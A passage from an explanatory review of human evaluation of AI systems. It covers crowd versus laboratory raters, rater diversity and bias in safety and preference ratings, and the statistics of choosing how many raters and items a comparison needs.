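*Number of raters in the studies by Jonell and colleagues, Iskender and colleagues and Naderi and colleagues. The speech crowds exclude people whose ratings the researchers removed.*

For the German summaries, 46 crowd workers supplied as many ratings as 71 laboratory participants. The same platform also supplied very different crowds for different tasks. Those 46 workers were 42 years old on average, but the 21 who rated the machine-made summaries averaged 28, about the same as the laboratory group, and 15 of the 21 were men. The crowd's low ratings of the machine-made summaries therefore came from a younger and more male group than its ratings of the other summaries.

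### When a few people do most of the work

The number of participants can hide how few people determined the result. Suppose each rater is consistently a little strict or lenient. Someone who supplies a large share of the ratings then pulls the average towards their own standard. If p_i is rater i's share of all the ratings, the group is worth only this many equally busy raters:

N = 1 / Σ p_i²

Ten people who each do a tenth of the work count as ten, but they count as two if one does 70% of the work and the other nine share the rest equally.

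In HANNA, the story collection by Chhun and colleagues, three workers gave 2,490 of the 3,168 ratings, or 79%. The crowd was equivalent to just under five equally busy people, even assuming that those three did equal amounts and everyone else rated only one story. Each story was rated by three different workers, and on average about 2.4 of its ratings came from these three. HANNA's ranking of story-writing systems therefore mostly reflects the tastes of three people, even though they were recruited from Mechanical Turk's very large workforce.

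Laboratory sessions limit how much one person can do, but researchers working online have to set a limit themselves. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) limited each worker to 200 tasks a day to keep the crowd varied. The workers judged whether an AI-generated picture mixed up two meanings of a word, such as by combining a palm tree with the palm of a hand. They took 3.8 seconds per picture on average. At that pace, a worker could reach the daily limit in about 13 minutes, and one who came back every day could still label thousands of pictures.

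Kaskov and colleagues praise crowdsourcing for bringing together people of different backgrounds and professions, and they expect this mix to be less biased than a uniform group. But most of the people who signed up never reached the main task.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Began the training | 7,765 |
| Passed the training and began the exam | 6,477 |
| Finished the exam | 5,297 |
| Got at least 18 of 21 answers right | 1,138 |

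Only 15% of those who began passed the exam. Such a test can change the mix of people without anyone noticing. If half the applicants are over 50 and they pass 10% of the time, while younger applicants pass 20% of the time, only a third of the final crowd will be over 50. Kaskov and colleagues report that the workers were between 18 and 94 years old, but a range depends only on the youngest and the oldest person. The workers came from two Russian platforms, so even if the crowd was varied within Russia, it may have had little experience of how people elsewhere read the same pictures.

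The researchers then set aside 9,496 pictures, about 9%, because even nine workers could not agree on them. That is reasonable if the aim is a dependable label, but it was most likely to remove pictures that different people see differently, and a varied crowd is most useful for rating those.

### Large, varied and representative

Even a large sample from a platform with many potential participants may not be representative. A sample is representative if the people in it resemble a chosen population, such as the adults of a country or the users of a chatbot, in the ways that affect their ratings.

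Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, made an unusual effort to recruit a broad crowd. They had 1,500 Prolific participants, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they recruited samples of at least 300 that matched census figures for age, ethnicity and gender.

Prolific offered census-matched samples for only two countries, both Western, and its workers elsewhere came mainly from Europe and North America. A single open study would have filled up with people from the countries with the most active workers, so the researchers ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas that gave each region of the world a similar number of places. The participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. This was partly because the two census-matched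 samples reserved at least 600 of the 1,500 places for Western countries.

Matching on age, ethnicity and gender also leaves other differences, such as how comfortable people who answer paid surveys are with technology.

### Why more raters cannot remove a shared bias

A rating can be thought of as the sum of four parts: the average opinion of the target population, a bias that the whole pool shares, the rater's personal deviation from the pool, and noise. The last two shrink in an average, but the shared bias is the same in every rating and stays at full size. If the bias is b and the other two parts together have a standard deviation of σ, the typical error of an average of n independent raters is

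√(b² + σ²/n)

For example, suppose σ is 1 point and the pool likes a system 0.3 points more than its users do.

| Raters | Typical error, no shared bias | Typical error, shared bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Here, 12 raters from an unbiased pool would give a better estimate than any number of raters from the biased pool. The biased study would also look precise. With 1,000 raters, its 95% confidence interval would extend only 0.06 points on either side of the average and would almost certainly miss the correct value.

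When researchers only compare systems, they mainly need to worry about a bias for or against one of them, such as the lower scores that English speakers gave to Japanese-accented speech, because a bias that affects every system equally doesn't change the ranking.

Researchers can correct some imbalances by weighting. Suppose 80 American raters give a chatbot 4.0 on average and 20 Indian raters give it 3.0. The plain average is 3.8. If half the users live in each country, the two group averages should count equally, which gives 3.5. Weighting reduces precision, so this average is only as precise as one from 64 raters split evenly between the countries.

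Weighting cannot correct for people who are missing from a sample. Everyone in the gesture study's Mechanical Turk group was in the United States, so no weighting could have made the group representative of the world. Similarly, weighting cannot make the PRISM data represent people who speak no English, because it includes none.

### Does a rater's background change the ratings?

Diversity matters only if people of different backgrounds give different ratings. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected enough ratings to look for such differences in judgements of a chatbot's safety. In each of 350 conversations, someone had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unacceptable reply. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States and removed 19 for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 each judged all 350 conversations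 by answering 16 questions about matters such as harm, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "yes" marked a conversation as unsafe.

The researchers wanted equal numbers of raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, but they missed that target even with this design. Of the final 104 raters, 49 belonged to Generation Z, the youngest of the three age groups.

Safety specialists at the researchers' company also labelled every conversation. Their label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the specialists said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse. Each conversation had about 100 votes, so chance can explain only a small part of such a one-sided difference. The crowd may have missed some dangers, or the specialists may have applied company rules that ordinary people did not share, but the figures do not show which.

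The companion paper *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a split within the crowd. A person told the chatbot that they should look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

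Many studies take the majority vote of three raters. At these rates, a majority of three Black raters would mark the conversation as unsafe 78% of the time, and a majority of three White raters 30% of the time. The verdict could depend on who was on the panel. But the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and with so few people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 34-point gap between individual Black and White raters runs from about 7 to 60 points.

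To find the general pattern, Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with others from the United States and India, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Their statistical model gave each rater and each conversation a separate baseline and estimated how ratings varied with ethnicity, gender, age and education.

Ethnicity alone had no clear effect, and the effect of gender was uncertain. Combinations of the two made more difference. By the model's estimate, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to find fault. These estimates depend on small groups, since only 24 of the 252 raters were in the paper's "Asian" category, which excludes South Asians. Age had a clear effect, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. In the text, older raters chose "safe" less often,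 but in a graph's caption, they chose "unsafe" less often.

The paper's summary figures don't clearly show how much of the variation is explained by raters' backgrounds. A model that included only the baselines for raters and conversations explained 58.8% of the variation. Adding the raters' characteristics and the round of data collection raised this to 60.4%. This small increase may understate the effect of background, because a rater's baseline already includes any constant influence of their background, which left little for the added details to explain.

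The added details explained 28% of the variation by themselves, but this figure could mislead in the opposite direction. The details included the round of data collection, which was linked to the largest differences, and the final round used different conversations. The models also fail to capture some reactions like those to the lynching example, because they include ethnicity's effect on a person's ratings in general but not on their response to a particular conversation.

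### Preferences across countries

PRISM covers more countries, but its participants chose their own topics. Each person started a conversation, rated the replies of up to four models on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", and continued with the model they liked best. The researchers then ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others.

The ranking changed with the participants' location. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. These models are several generations old, so the rankings are useful only as evidence about raters.

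Chance could account for part of these shifts. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the results varied so much that the ten best models were hard to separate. At most 900 participants came from all the countries outside the United Kingdom and the United States combined, so the regional groups cannot have been very large. The examples are also the largest shifts the researchers found among 21 models.

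People may also have rated models differently because they discussed different topics. Their backgrounds had some influence on what they discussed, and in tests of whether background predicted topic, 11% of the links were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. If Americans asked a model about subjects it handled badly, its low rating in the United States would not show that Americans have different standards. But the researchers report that preferences still differed within groups of matching prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists or something very similar.

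### Telling cultural differences from noise

Two groups' ratings can differ because the groups see things differently or because their ratings are noisy. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) devised a way to separate these explanations. People in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur made four million judgements of the facial expressions in the same set of videos. The method also works for AI outputs, or any other items that two groups have both rated.

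The measure resembles Cohen's kappa, except that each pair of ratings includes one from each city. It therefore gives the agreement between cities, corrected for chance.

This figure alone can mislead, because noisy raters disagree with everyone, including their neighbours. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the agreement within each city:

normalised agreement = agreement between cities / √(agreement within city 1 × agreement within city 2)

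Suppose agreement is 0.30 within one city, 0.40 within the other and 0.28 between them. The normalised figure is 0.28 / √(0.30 × 0.40), or about 0.81. People in different cities agree almost as well as people in the same city, so most of the disagreement is not cultural. If agreement between cities were only 0.15, the normalised figure would be 0.43, which would point to a real difference between the groups.

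The normalised figure approximates how strongly the two cities' average ratings would correlate if each city had unlimited raters. It could also help to compare a crowd with a laboratory group. A low value would show that the two pools see the items differently, even if both contain careless people, but not which pool is closer to the system's users.

### Two comparisons that leave the cause unclear

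Of the three speech tests by Naderi and colleagues, the crowd and laboratory rankings matched least well for the Swiss German recordings, which Swiss listeners rated in the laboratory and mostly Germans rated online. Random error probably explains little of the mismatch, since the reported confidence intervals suggest it would produce a typical gap of about 0.11 points between the groups' averages, and the actual gap was 0.32. The other two tests weaken the case that nationality explains the mismatch. The gap was also 0.32 for the American English recordings, where the researchers report no such difference in nationality between the groups. The rankings matched best for the British English recordings, even though the crowd workers who rated them were based in the United States. Evidently, a different accent does not always disturb a ranking, and other differences between the groups can disturb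 it just as much.

The evidence on fiction has a similar weakness. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five collections of stories by people and AI systems, with ratings from 101 readers. They argue that studies reach opposite conclusions about AI fiction largely because their readers value different things.

| Readers | AI system | Human writers | AI text preferred |
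|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Small language model | Average writers | 58% |
| 10 literature students | 12 language models | Writing students | 23% |
| 6 literary experts | GPT-4 | Novelist Patricio Pron | 13% |
| 7 critics and writers | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Authors in *The New Yorker* | 2% |

*How often readers preferred the AI text in four of the collections, from Marco and colleagues. The fifth collection is HANNA.*

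The share falls steeply as the readers become more expert, but the more expert readers also read stronger human writing. Business students might have preferred the *New Yorker* stories too, and literary critics might have disliked the average writers as much as the students did.

Marco and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't rely on these percentages. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and changes of mood, and trained a separate program for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader would prefer. They then sorted the readers by which features mattered most to the predictions. The sorting procedure had no information about anyone's expertise, but it produced one group made up mainly of ordinary readers and another mainly of experts. Sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading mattered most in the first group, while the range of themes,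 the rhythm and the emotional tone mattered more in the second.

This supports the idea that there are different kinds of reader, but the two groups had mostly read different texts. A feature can only help to predict preferences if it varies between the texts, so the sorting may partly reflect differences between the two collections of texts. Isolating the effect of the reader requires both groups to read the same stories. Karpinska and colleagues did this with English teachers and crowd workers, and the teachers favoured the human-written stories more strongly.

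### Do diverse panels make better choices?

Kirk and colleagues tested the link between diversity and bias more directly. They drew panels from their census-matched samples, let each panel choose the model it rated highest, and calculated how satisfied different groups would be if everyone had to use that model. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all White or all at least 45 years old.

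Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. Narrow panels also tended to choose models that were worse for the people they left out. In the American sample, panels of 100 men made worse choices for the population as a whole than mixed panels of the same size.

More surprisingly, the all-White panels appeared to serve the whole American sample better than representative panels did, but they served non-White participants worse. This is possibly because an all-White panel identifies the majority's favourite more reliably, and the majority dominates the average. In this case, a more diverse panel was fairer to a minority but did not raise average satisfaction. Whether it was less biased depends on whether the researcher's goal is fairness to minorities or average satisfaction.

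No choice of model could please everyone. Americans gave the most popular model the highest rating only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three random others.

### Is disagreement an error or a finding?

Researchers traditionally treat disagreement between raters as error and remove it by averaging or voting. This makes sense when a question has a correct answer. If a chatbot states the wrong dose of a medicine, a rater who thinks the dose is right has made a mistake, whatever their background. A single label is also practical because a company must either block a reply or allow it.

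Aroyo and colleagues take the opposite view. They deliberately call the differences between their raters "diversity" instead of "bias", and they keep every rating with the age, gender and ethnicity of the person who gave it. An average would lose that information. If half of all raters call a reply unsafe, the split may be the same in every group, which could mean that the reply or the question is unclear. But the average is also 50% when 90% of one group and 10% of another equally large group call the reply unsafe, and in that case the two groups disagree.

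But not all disagreement is worth keeping. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of opinion from mistakes, badly designed questions and poor items. This difficulty arose in their own project, where Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one sign of unreliability. They inspected each suspicious case by hand before removing anyone, which gives some protection to people with rare but sincere views.

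Results by group also need many more raters. With 25 people in a group, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Testing for many differences also produces false positives. Five ethnic groups form ten pairs, so comparing every pair on 350 conversations would take 3,500 tests. At the usual 5% level, about 175 would be significant even if the groups had identical opinions. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing a few groups in advance and recruiting enough people in each.

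The most useful check when comparing AI systems is whether each group of raters ranks them in the same order. If they all do, the result does not depend on the exact mix of raters, so an unrepresentative crowd matters less. If younger people prefer system A and older people prefer system B, the overall winner depends on how many of each took part. The right choice then depends on who will use the system and how much weight each group should have.

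## How many raters and how many items does a dependable comparison need?

A researcher comparing two AI systems can spend the budget on more items, more raters or more ratings of each item. To find out which system has the better average score, the best plan is usually to use many items and many raters, with only one rating per item. Several ratings per item are worthwhile when the researcher wants to score individual items or measure how much raters' opinions differ.

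### Three sources of error

Suppose each rater scores two summaries of the same article, one by system A and one by system B. Subtracting B's score from A's gives the difference for that rater and that article. It has four parts:

difference = average gap between the systems + item effect + rater effect + residual

An item effect occurs if, for example, A is unusually good at summarising sports reports, and a rater effect occurs if one person likes A's style more than most people do. The residual is whatever is left, such as a misclick or one person's odd reaction to one article.

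A study averages many such differences. With N items, R raters who share the work equally, and K ratings per item, the variance of the average is

variance = item variance / N + rater variance / R + residual variance / (N·K)

Here, a rating is one person's judgement of both systems on one item. The standard error is the square root of the variance of the measured difference, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of that difference.

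The formula leaves out a rater's general strictness because strictness lowers both scores equally and cancels when the scores are subtracted. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show the same for psychology experiments in which every participant experiences both conditions. "Rater variance" therefore means how much people differ in their preference for A over B. If separate groups rated the two systems, differences in strictness would add further error.

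| Term | What makes it large | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Item variance / N | Each system is better at different items | More items, in either setting |
| Rater variance / R | People prefer different systems | More people, which is easier with a crowd |
| Residual variance / (N·K) | Slips, distractions, misread questions | Supervision in a laboratory, or more ratings from a crowd |

A laboratory group may also have lower rater variance because its members resemble one another. The result is then a more precise estimate, but only of what similar people would prefer.

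R can also be much smaller than the number of people who signed up. When a few people do most of the work, R should be the equivalent number of equally busy raters, which was just under five for the HANNA stories.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher can pay for 600 ratings and collects one for each of 600 items. The ratings can come from 100 crowd workers or from 20 laboratory participants, who make fewer careless mistakes.

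| | Crowd | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 100 | 20 |
| Items, one rating each | 600 | 600 |
| Item variance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Residual variance | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Standard error if rater variance is 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.081 |
| Standard error if rater variance is 0.01 | 0.053 | 0.045 |

*All figures are invented.*

With a rater variance of 0.1, the variance of the crowd's result is 0.4/600 + 0.1/100 + 1.2/600, or about 0.0037, which gives a standard error of about 0.061. Each laboratory rating is much less noisy, but the laboratory's result is less precise because it depends on the preferences of only 20 people. With a rater variance of 0.01, people largely agree about the two systems, so the laboratory's less noisy ratings make its result more precise than the crowd's.

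The two settings are equally precise when the rater variance is about 0.03. A typical rater's preference for A over B then differs from the group's average by about 0.17 points, which is small on a five-point scale. The better setting can therefore depend on differences in taste that a researcher would hardly notice without measuring them.

In the first case, even with unlimited items, the laboratory's standard error could not fall below √(0.1/20), or 0.071, which is still larger than the crowd's. Doubling the participants to 40 while keeping 600 items would reduce it to 0.063.

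A bias shared by the whole pool appears in none of the three terms, so changing N, R or K cannot reduce it. The formula also doesn't account for random clicking shrinking the measured gap between systems, so a crowd with many random clickers would compare systems less reliably than its standard error suggests.

### What happens when researchers ignore the rater term

Many standard significance tests treat every rating as independent. They leave out variation between raters, so they underestimate the standard error when a few people do all the rating.

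In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert measured how the number of raters affects the rate of false results. They recruited 60 Prolific workers to rate summaries for coherence and another 60 to rate them for repetition. From these ratings they estimated how much people and documents vary, then simulated studies of equally good systems, with 100 documents and three ratings per summary. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of such studies. When the same three people rated everything, two common tests found a difference in about 40% of studies. When the ratings were spread across 60 raters, the rate fell to about 8%.

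Small groups of raters are common. Steen and Markert reviewed 95 evaluations of summaries from 2017 to 2019, and 58 did not report the total number of raters. Of the 37 that did, 25 used five or fewer.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found the problem in their own benchmark. Eight language models each summarised the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers then each rated all eight models' emojis for the same 290 sentences from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 scores.

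In Sadab and Sakhawat's analysis of ratings from three people, an ordinary test found a significant difference between the two models in 19 of 28 pairs. When they treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population, none of the differences was significant. The ranking also depended heavily on which raters were included. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third with all three raters, first when one was left out, and last when a different one was left out.

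Their published figures imply a rater variance of about 0.14 for the difference between two models and a residual variance of about 1.3, both close to the crowd's values in the invented example. But with only three raters, the standard error is about 0.22 points, and even an unlimited number of sentences would have reduced it only to 0.21. Ignoring the rater term would make the standard error appear to be under 0.05. The best and worst models were 0.34 points apart, so the ranking was very uncertain, although the ordinary test made it look precise.

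Answer length was one cause of the disagreement. Each extra emoji raised one rater's score by 0.33 points on average and another's by 0.09, while the third rater scored longer answers slightly lower. The panel's average hid these differences, and the models that used the most emojis ranked highest.

Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters for the same 290 sentences. That is probably too few, because the estimate seems to treat the observed spread between the models' averages as real. If all eight models were equally good, disagreement between three raters would be expected to produce an even larger spread. The data don't show that the models are equal, though, because a test with three raters can detect only large and consistent differences.

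### The case for one rating per item

A fixed budget limits the total number of ratings, N·K, so collecting three ratings per item instead of one means using a third as many items. This triples the item term and leaves the residual term unchanged. The rater term also stays the same if the same number of people share the work. In the invented example, with a rater variance of 0.1, using 200 items with three ratings each would raise the crowd's standard error from 0.061 to 0.071.

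Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion with real ratings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Seven professional translators marked errors in German translations of 181 English documents, and six did the same for Chinese translations. Three translators rated each translation, so the researchers could simulate smaller studies by using only some of the ratings.

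They judged each design by its stable ranking probability, which they calculated from pairs of simulated studies that used that design. A pair counts as stable only if every significant difference between systems in the first study has the same direction in the second, even if it isn't significant there. The stable ranking probability is the share of pairs that are stable.

Suppose the first study finds that A is significantly better than B and C is significantly better than D. If the second study has A slightly ahead of B but D slightly ahead of C, the pair of studies fails because one of the significant differences reversed. This is a strict standard when there are many systems. If a study found 50 significant differences and each had an independent 99% chance of keeping its direction, all 50 would keep it only 61% of the time.

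A study that finds no significant differences automatically passes this measure, so a design can look stable because it detects very few differences. The measure also cannot show whether a stable ranking is correct, as Riley and colleagues acknowledge.

For both languages, one rating on each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of n/2 documents. Rankings were also more stable when one translator rated all the systems' versions of a document. For German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations without restriction. Translators differed substantially in strictness, so one might call an error minor and another call it major, and having the same translator rate every version removes the effect of those differences.

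Splitting the work evenly between translators made rankings more stable for German but less stable for Chinese. Riley and colleagues point out that the Chinese translators agreed well on the overall ranking but poorly on individual documents, so letting one person rate a large block gave consistent results. The simulation may also have exaggerated the benefit of having one translator rate each block. The Chinese documents were in two blocks with three translators each, which allowed only nine combinations. About one in nine pairs of such studies would therefore contain the same ratings, and their rankings would match automatically.

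Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not apply to untrained raters. But Steen and Markert, whose raters were an online crowd, also found that one rating per summary was better for comparing systems. When they drew smaller studies of equal size from their data, those with one rating per summary matched the full results at least as well as those with several, and usually better. So a lack of expertise doesn't seem to reverse the advice.

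Their data also show that a crowd's average scores for systems can be consistent even when its individual ratings agree poorly. For coherence, rated from 1 to 7, alpha was only 0.22. Yet when they split the study into halves with no raters or documents in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. There were only five sets of summaries, and their averages were fairly far apart (3.52 to 5.25), which made a high correlation easier to reach.

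If each item has only one rating, researchers cannot calculate agreement between raters. They can solve this by having several people rate a small subset of the items.

Several ratings per item also make sense when few items are available. If only 100 suitable articles exist, extra ratings still reduce the residual term, and new raters reduce the rater term. But the item term remains, and *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that even with unlimited participants, a study may have a low chance of detecting a real difference. With an item variance of 0.4 and 100 articles, the standard error cannot fall below 0.063. The item term disappears only if the researcher wants to know which system is better on those articles alone.

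### The case for up to 100 ratings per item

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) give nearly the opposite advice in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They find that five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures and that up to 100 can be worthwhile, even if this means using fewer items.

They studied a different kind of comparison, in which the models do the same task as the raters, such as scoring how toxic a social media comment is, and the better model is the one whose answers are closer to the raters' answers. Researchers make this comparison when they test an automatic judge or a content filter. In the studies described so far, people rate the systems' outputs directly.

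Homan and colleagues used a simulator because no existing dataset had enough ratings. They fitted it to real data, including 107,620 comments with five toxicity ratings each. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the human raters, and model B drew from a slightly distorted version. The researchers then tested which combinations of items and ratings would reveal that A was better.

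One of their main measures was the mean absolute error, which is the distance between the model's average answer and the raters' average answer on each item, averaged over the items. Another invented example shows why this measure needs many ratings per item. Suppose people's average toxicity score for a comment is 3.0, model A's is also 3.0 and model B's is 3.1. The answers from people and from each model have a standard deviation of 1.

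| Answers per comment from each source | Expected distance from people, model A | Expected distance from people, model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.128 | 1.131 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.113 | 0.140 | 0.027 |

*Calculated for normally distributed answers.*

With one answer from each source, even the perfect model is on average more than a point away from the human answer, which hides B's small error almost completely. With 100 answers, the gap between the perfect model and B is nearly ten times as large. By contrast, the expected average difference between two systems' quality scores does not depend on how many people rate each item. This contrast explains much of the conflict with Riley and colleagues.

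Even in this kind of comparison, Homan and colleagues recommend more items rather than more ratings per item for one measure, the number of items on which each model is closer to the human average. They do so because a small change in the scores rarely changes which model is closer. They acknowledge that comparing people's ratings of generated text would need a different measure, though they expect the same general method to work.

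### Majority votes and ranges of opinion

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulation to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500. For each combination, they tested whether the simulation could show that an accurate model was better than one whose answers were mixed with noise.

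Two of their measures gave very different results. Accuracy checks only whether the most common human label matches the model's most common label, while total variation compares the share of answers each label received. If 60% of people and 80% of a model's answers label a comment toxic, accuracy counts a match, while total variation records a difference of 20 percentage points for each label.

| Data | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: ratings per item |
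|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

*The smallest total that produced a significant result, and the best number of ratings per item at that total, from Pandita and colleagues. The weaker model's answers were 30% noise.*

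When models were compared on accuracy, one rating per item was usually best, and adding more could make the comparison less reliable. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, the better model had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rating on each of 2,500 items, but only 23% of the time with 250 ratings on each of ten items. A majority vote hides small flaws, so both models often get the same label on an item, and with only ten items their accuracy scores can easily tie.

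In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of this research, Korn and Welty (2026) similarly recommend more items for checking a model against the majority vote and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. They also warn that the usual one to five raters per item are often insufficient. That warning does not apply to every evaluation, since their own results favour very few ratings per item when the metric is accuracy.

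The numbers for total variation also need caution, because some come from designs with very few items. In the last row of the table, 250 ratings at 240 per item cover only one tweet. The best design for chatbot safety has about six conversations, which is too few for choosing an AI system, because the system might be good at those six and bad at others.

So few items are enough in the simulation because the weaker model is a degraded version of the better one across all items. Real systems usually have different strengths, so one may be better at medical questions and the other at legal ones. This increases the item variance and makes using only a few items much riskier. Pandita and colleagues say they have not validated their recommendations with newly collected data.

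Even for a single measure, the best number of ratings per item depends on the statistic used. For total variation on the chatbot conversations, 80 ratings gave the lowest p-value, but seven gave the narrowest confidence interval.

### When the same people rate everything

The 2024 and 2025 simulations treat each item's ratings as if they came from new people. In practice, the same person usually rates many items and brings the same habits to each. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, compared simulations that preserve this pattern with ones that ignore it.

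They used the DICES data, in which every rater had judged all 350 chatbot conversations, and picked either a new set of raters for each conversation or one set for all of them. For toxic comments, which groups of raters had judged in batches of 20, they either kept the batches together or ignored them.

| Data | Raters' habits across items | Total ratings needed | Best number per item |
|---|---|---|---|
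| Chatbot safety (DICES) | Ignored | 1,000 | 40 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | Included | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | Ignored | 500 | 9 |
| Toxic comments | Included | 1,000 | 20 |

*Results for mean absolute error when the weaker model's answers were 30% noise, from Pandita and colleagues' 2026 study.*

For DICES, the total stayed at 1,000 ratings, so increasing the ratings per conversation from 40 to 100 reduced the number of conversations from 25 to ten. The best number of ratings per conversation could be higher than 100, because the researchers tested nothing above that. For accuracy on the toxic comments, including raters' habits raised the total from 500 to 2,500 ratings, but one rating per comment remained best.

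The formula helps explain the rise from 40 to 100. When everyone rates every item, the number of ratings per item (K) equals the number of raters (R), so a study can reduce the rater term only by collecting more ratings per item. A crowd study can avoid this by giving different items to different people, which allows R to be large even if K is 1.

In the earlier invented example, 100 crowd workers each rated six different items, and the standard error was 0.061. If 12 workers all rated the same 50 items instead, the total would still be 600 ratings, but the standard error would be 0.135. That is close to the best way to split 600 ratings when everyone rates every item. For comparing average quality, the 2026 results are therefore better evidence for recruiting more people than for collecting more ratings of each item.

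The size of the rater pool also matters. Riley and colleagues had only six or seven translators per language, and the second rating of each document came from someone already in that group, so it added little new opinion. Their simulated repetitions drew on the same few translators, so rankings might be less stable with an entirely new team than their figures suggest.

Small changes in a simulation can matter as much as the choice of measure. For accuracy on DICES, the 2025 simulation needed 1,000 ratings, one per item, while the 2026 simulation needed 5,000, at 40 per item, even with raters' habits left out. The first drew labels from a fitted statistical distribution and the second resampled real ones, and they added noise to the weaker model in slightly different ways. A number such as 40 or 100 is therefore a poor rule for other studies.

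### Planning a study

Researchers are safer estimating the three variances for their own task with a pilot study in which several people rate the same items for both systems. Judd and colleagues recommend a mixed model, a statistical method that separately estimates the variation from items, raters and other causes.

The researcher must also decide the smallest difference the study should be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error must be no more than about the difference divided by 2.8. Suppose the difference is 0.1 points, each crowd worker rates six items and each laboratory participant rates 30, with one rating per item and the same variances as in the first invented example.

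| Rater variance | Crowd workers | Crowd ratings | Laboratory participants | Laboratory ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 288 | 1,728 | 102 | 3,060 |
| 0.01 | 217 | 1,302 | 32 | 960 |

When raters' preferences differ a lot, a laboratory study needs nearly twice as many ratings as a crowdsourced one, even though its ratings are less noisy. When preferences differ little, it needs about a quarter fewer. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take only a quarter as many people and ratings in each case, so the required numbers depend heavily on how close the systems are.

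*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, found that similar numbers were needed. Listeners compared pairs of recordings, and the ranking usually became stable with 100 to 200 raters, depending on the number of systems. With 200 raters, it took about 500 sentences to rank three systems and about 1,000 to rank five or seven. The researchers called a ranking stable if it correlated at 0.95 or more with the ranking from the full study. Because the full study included the same ratings, a new study with different listeners would probably need more people to reach the same correlation.

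## Why is replicability counted in favour of crowdsourcing?

Replicability counts in favour of crowdsourcing because a crowd study is easier to repeat than a laboratory study. But repeating it requires a full description of the task, a platform that still exists and workers who give their own answers.

### The argument

The case for the crowd rests on four premises:

1. New AI systems keep appearing, so researchers must keep adding them to a benchmark.
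2. Other groups must be able to collect ratings that are comparable with the old ones.
3. Researchers can publish a crowd task as code, instructions, screening rules and pay, and others can then run it from anywhere.
4. Nobody can copy a laboratory's local participants and staff.

Evaluations of gestures for virtual characters are hard to compare across papers. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 24 recent papers, each with its own system, and looked for human comparisons between every pair of systems. Of the 276 pairs, only 19 had been compared directly. For another 55, both papers had compared their systems with the same third system, though often an old one. The remaining 202 pairs had neither kind of comparison. Even the indirect comparisons were little help, because the papers asked different questions, used different rating scales and showed different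 characters.

Nagy and colleagues propose a public leaderboard that would accept new systems at any time and return crowd ratings within a week or two. To keep the ratings comparable, they plan to publish scripts that automate the crowd study, along with fixed rules for recruitment, attention checks and the time of day. A laboratory would struggle to return ratings that quickly, since the sessions for the 50 German summaries took 51 days.

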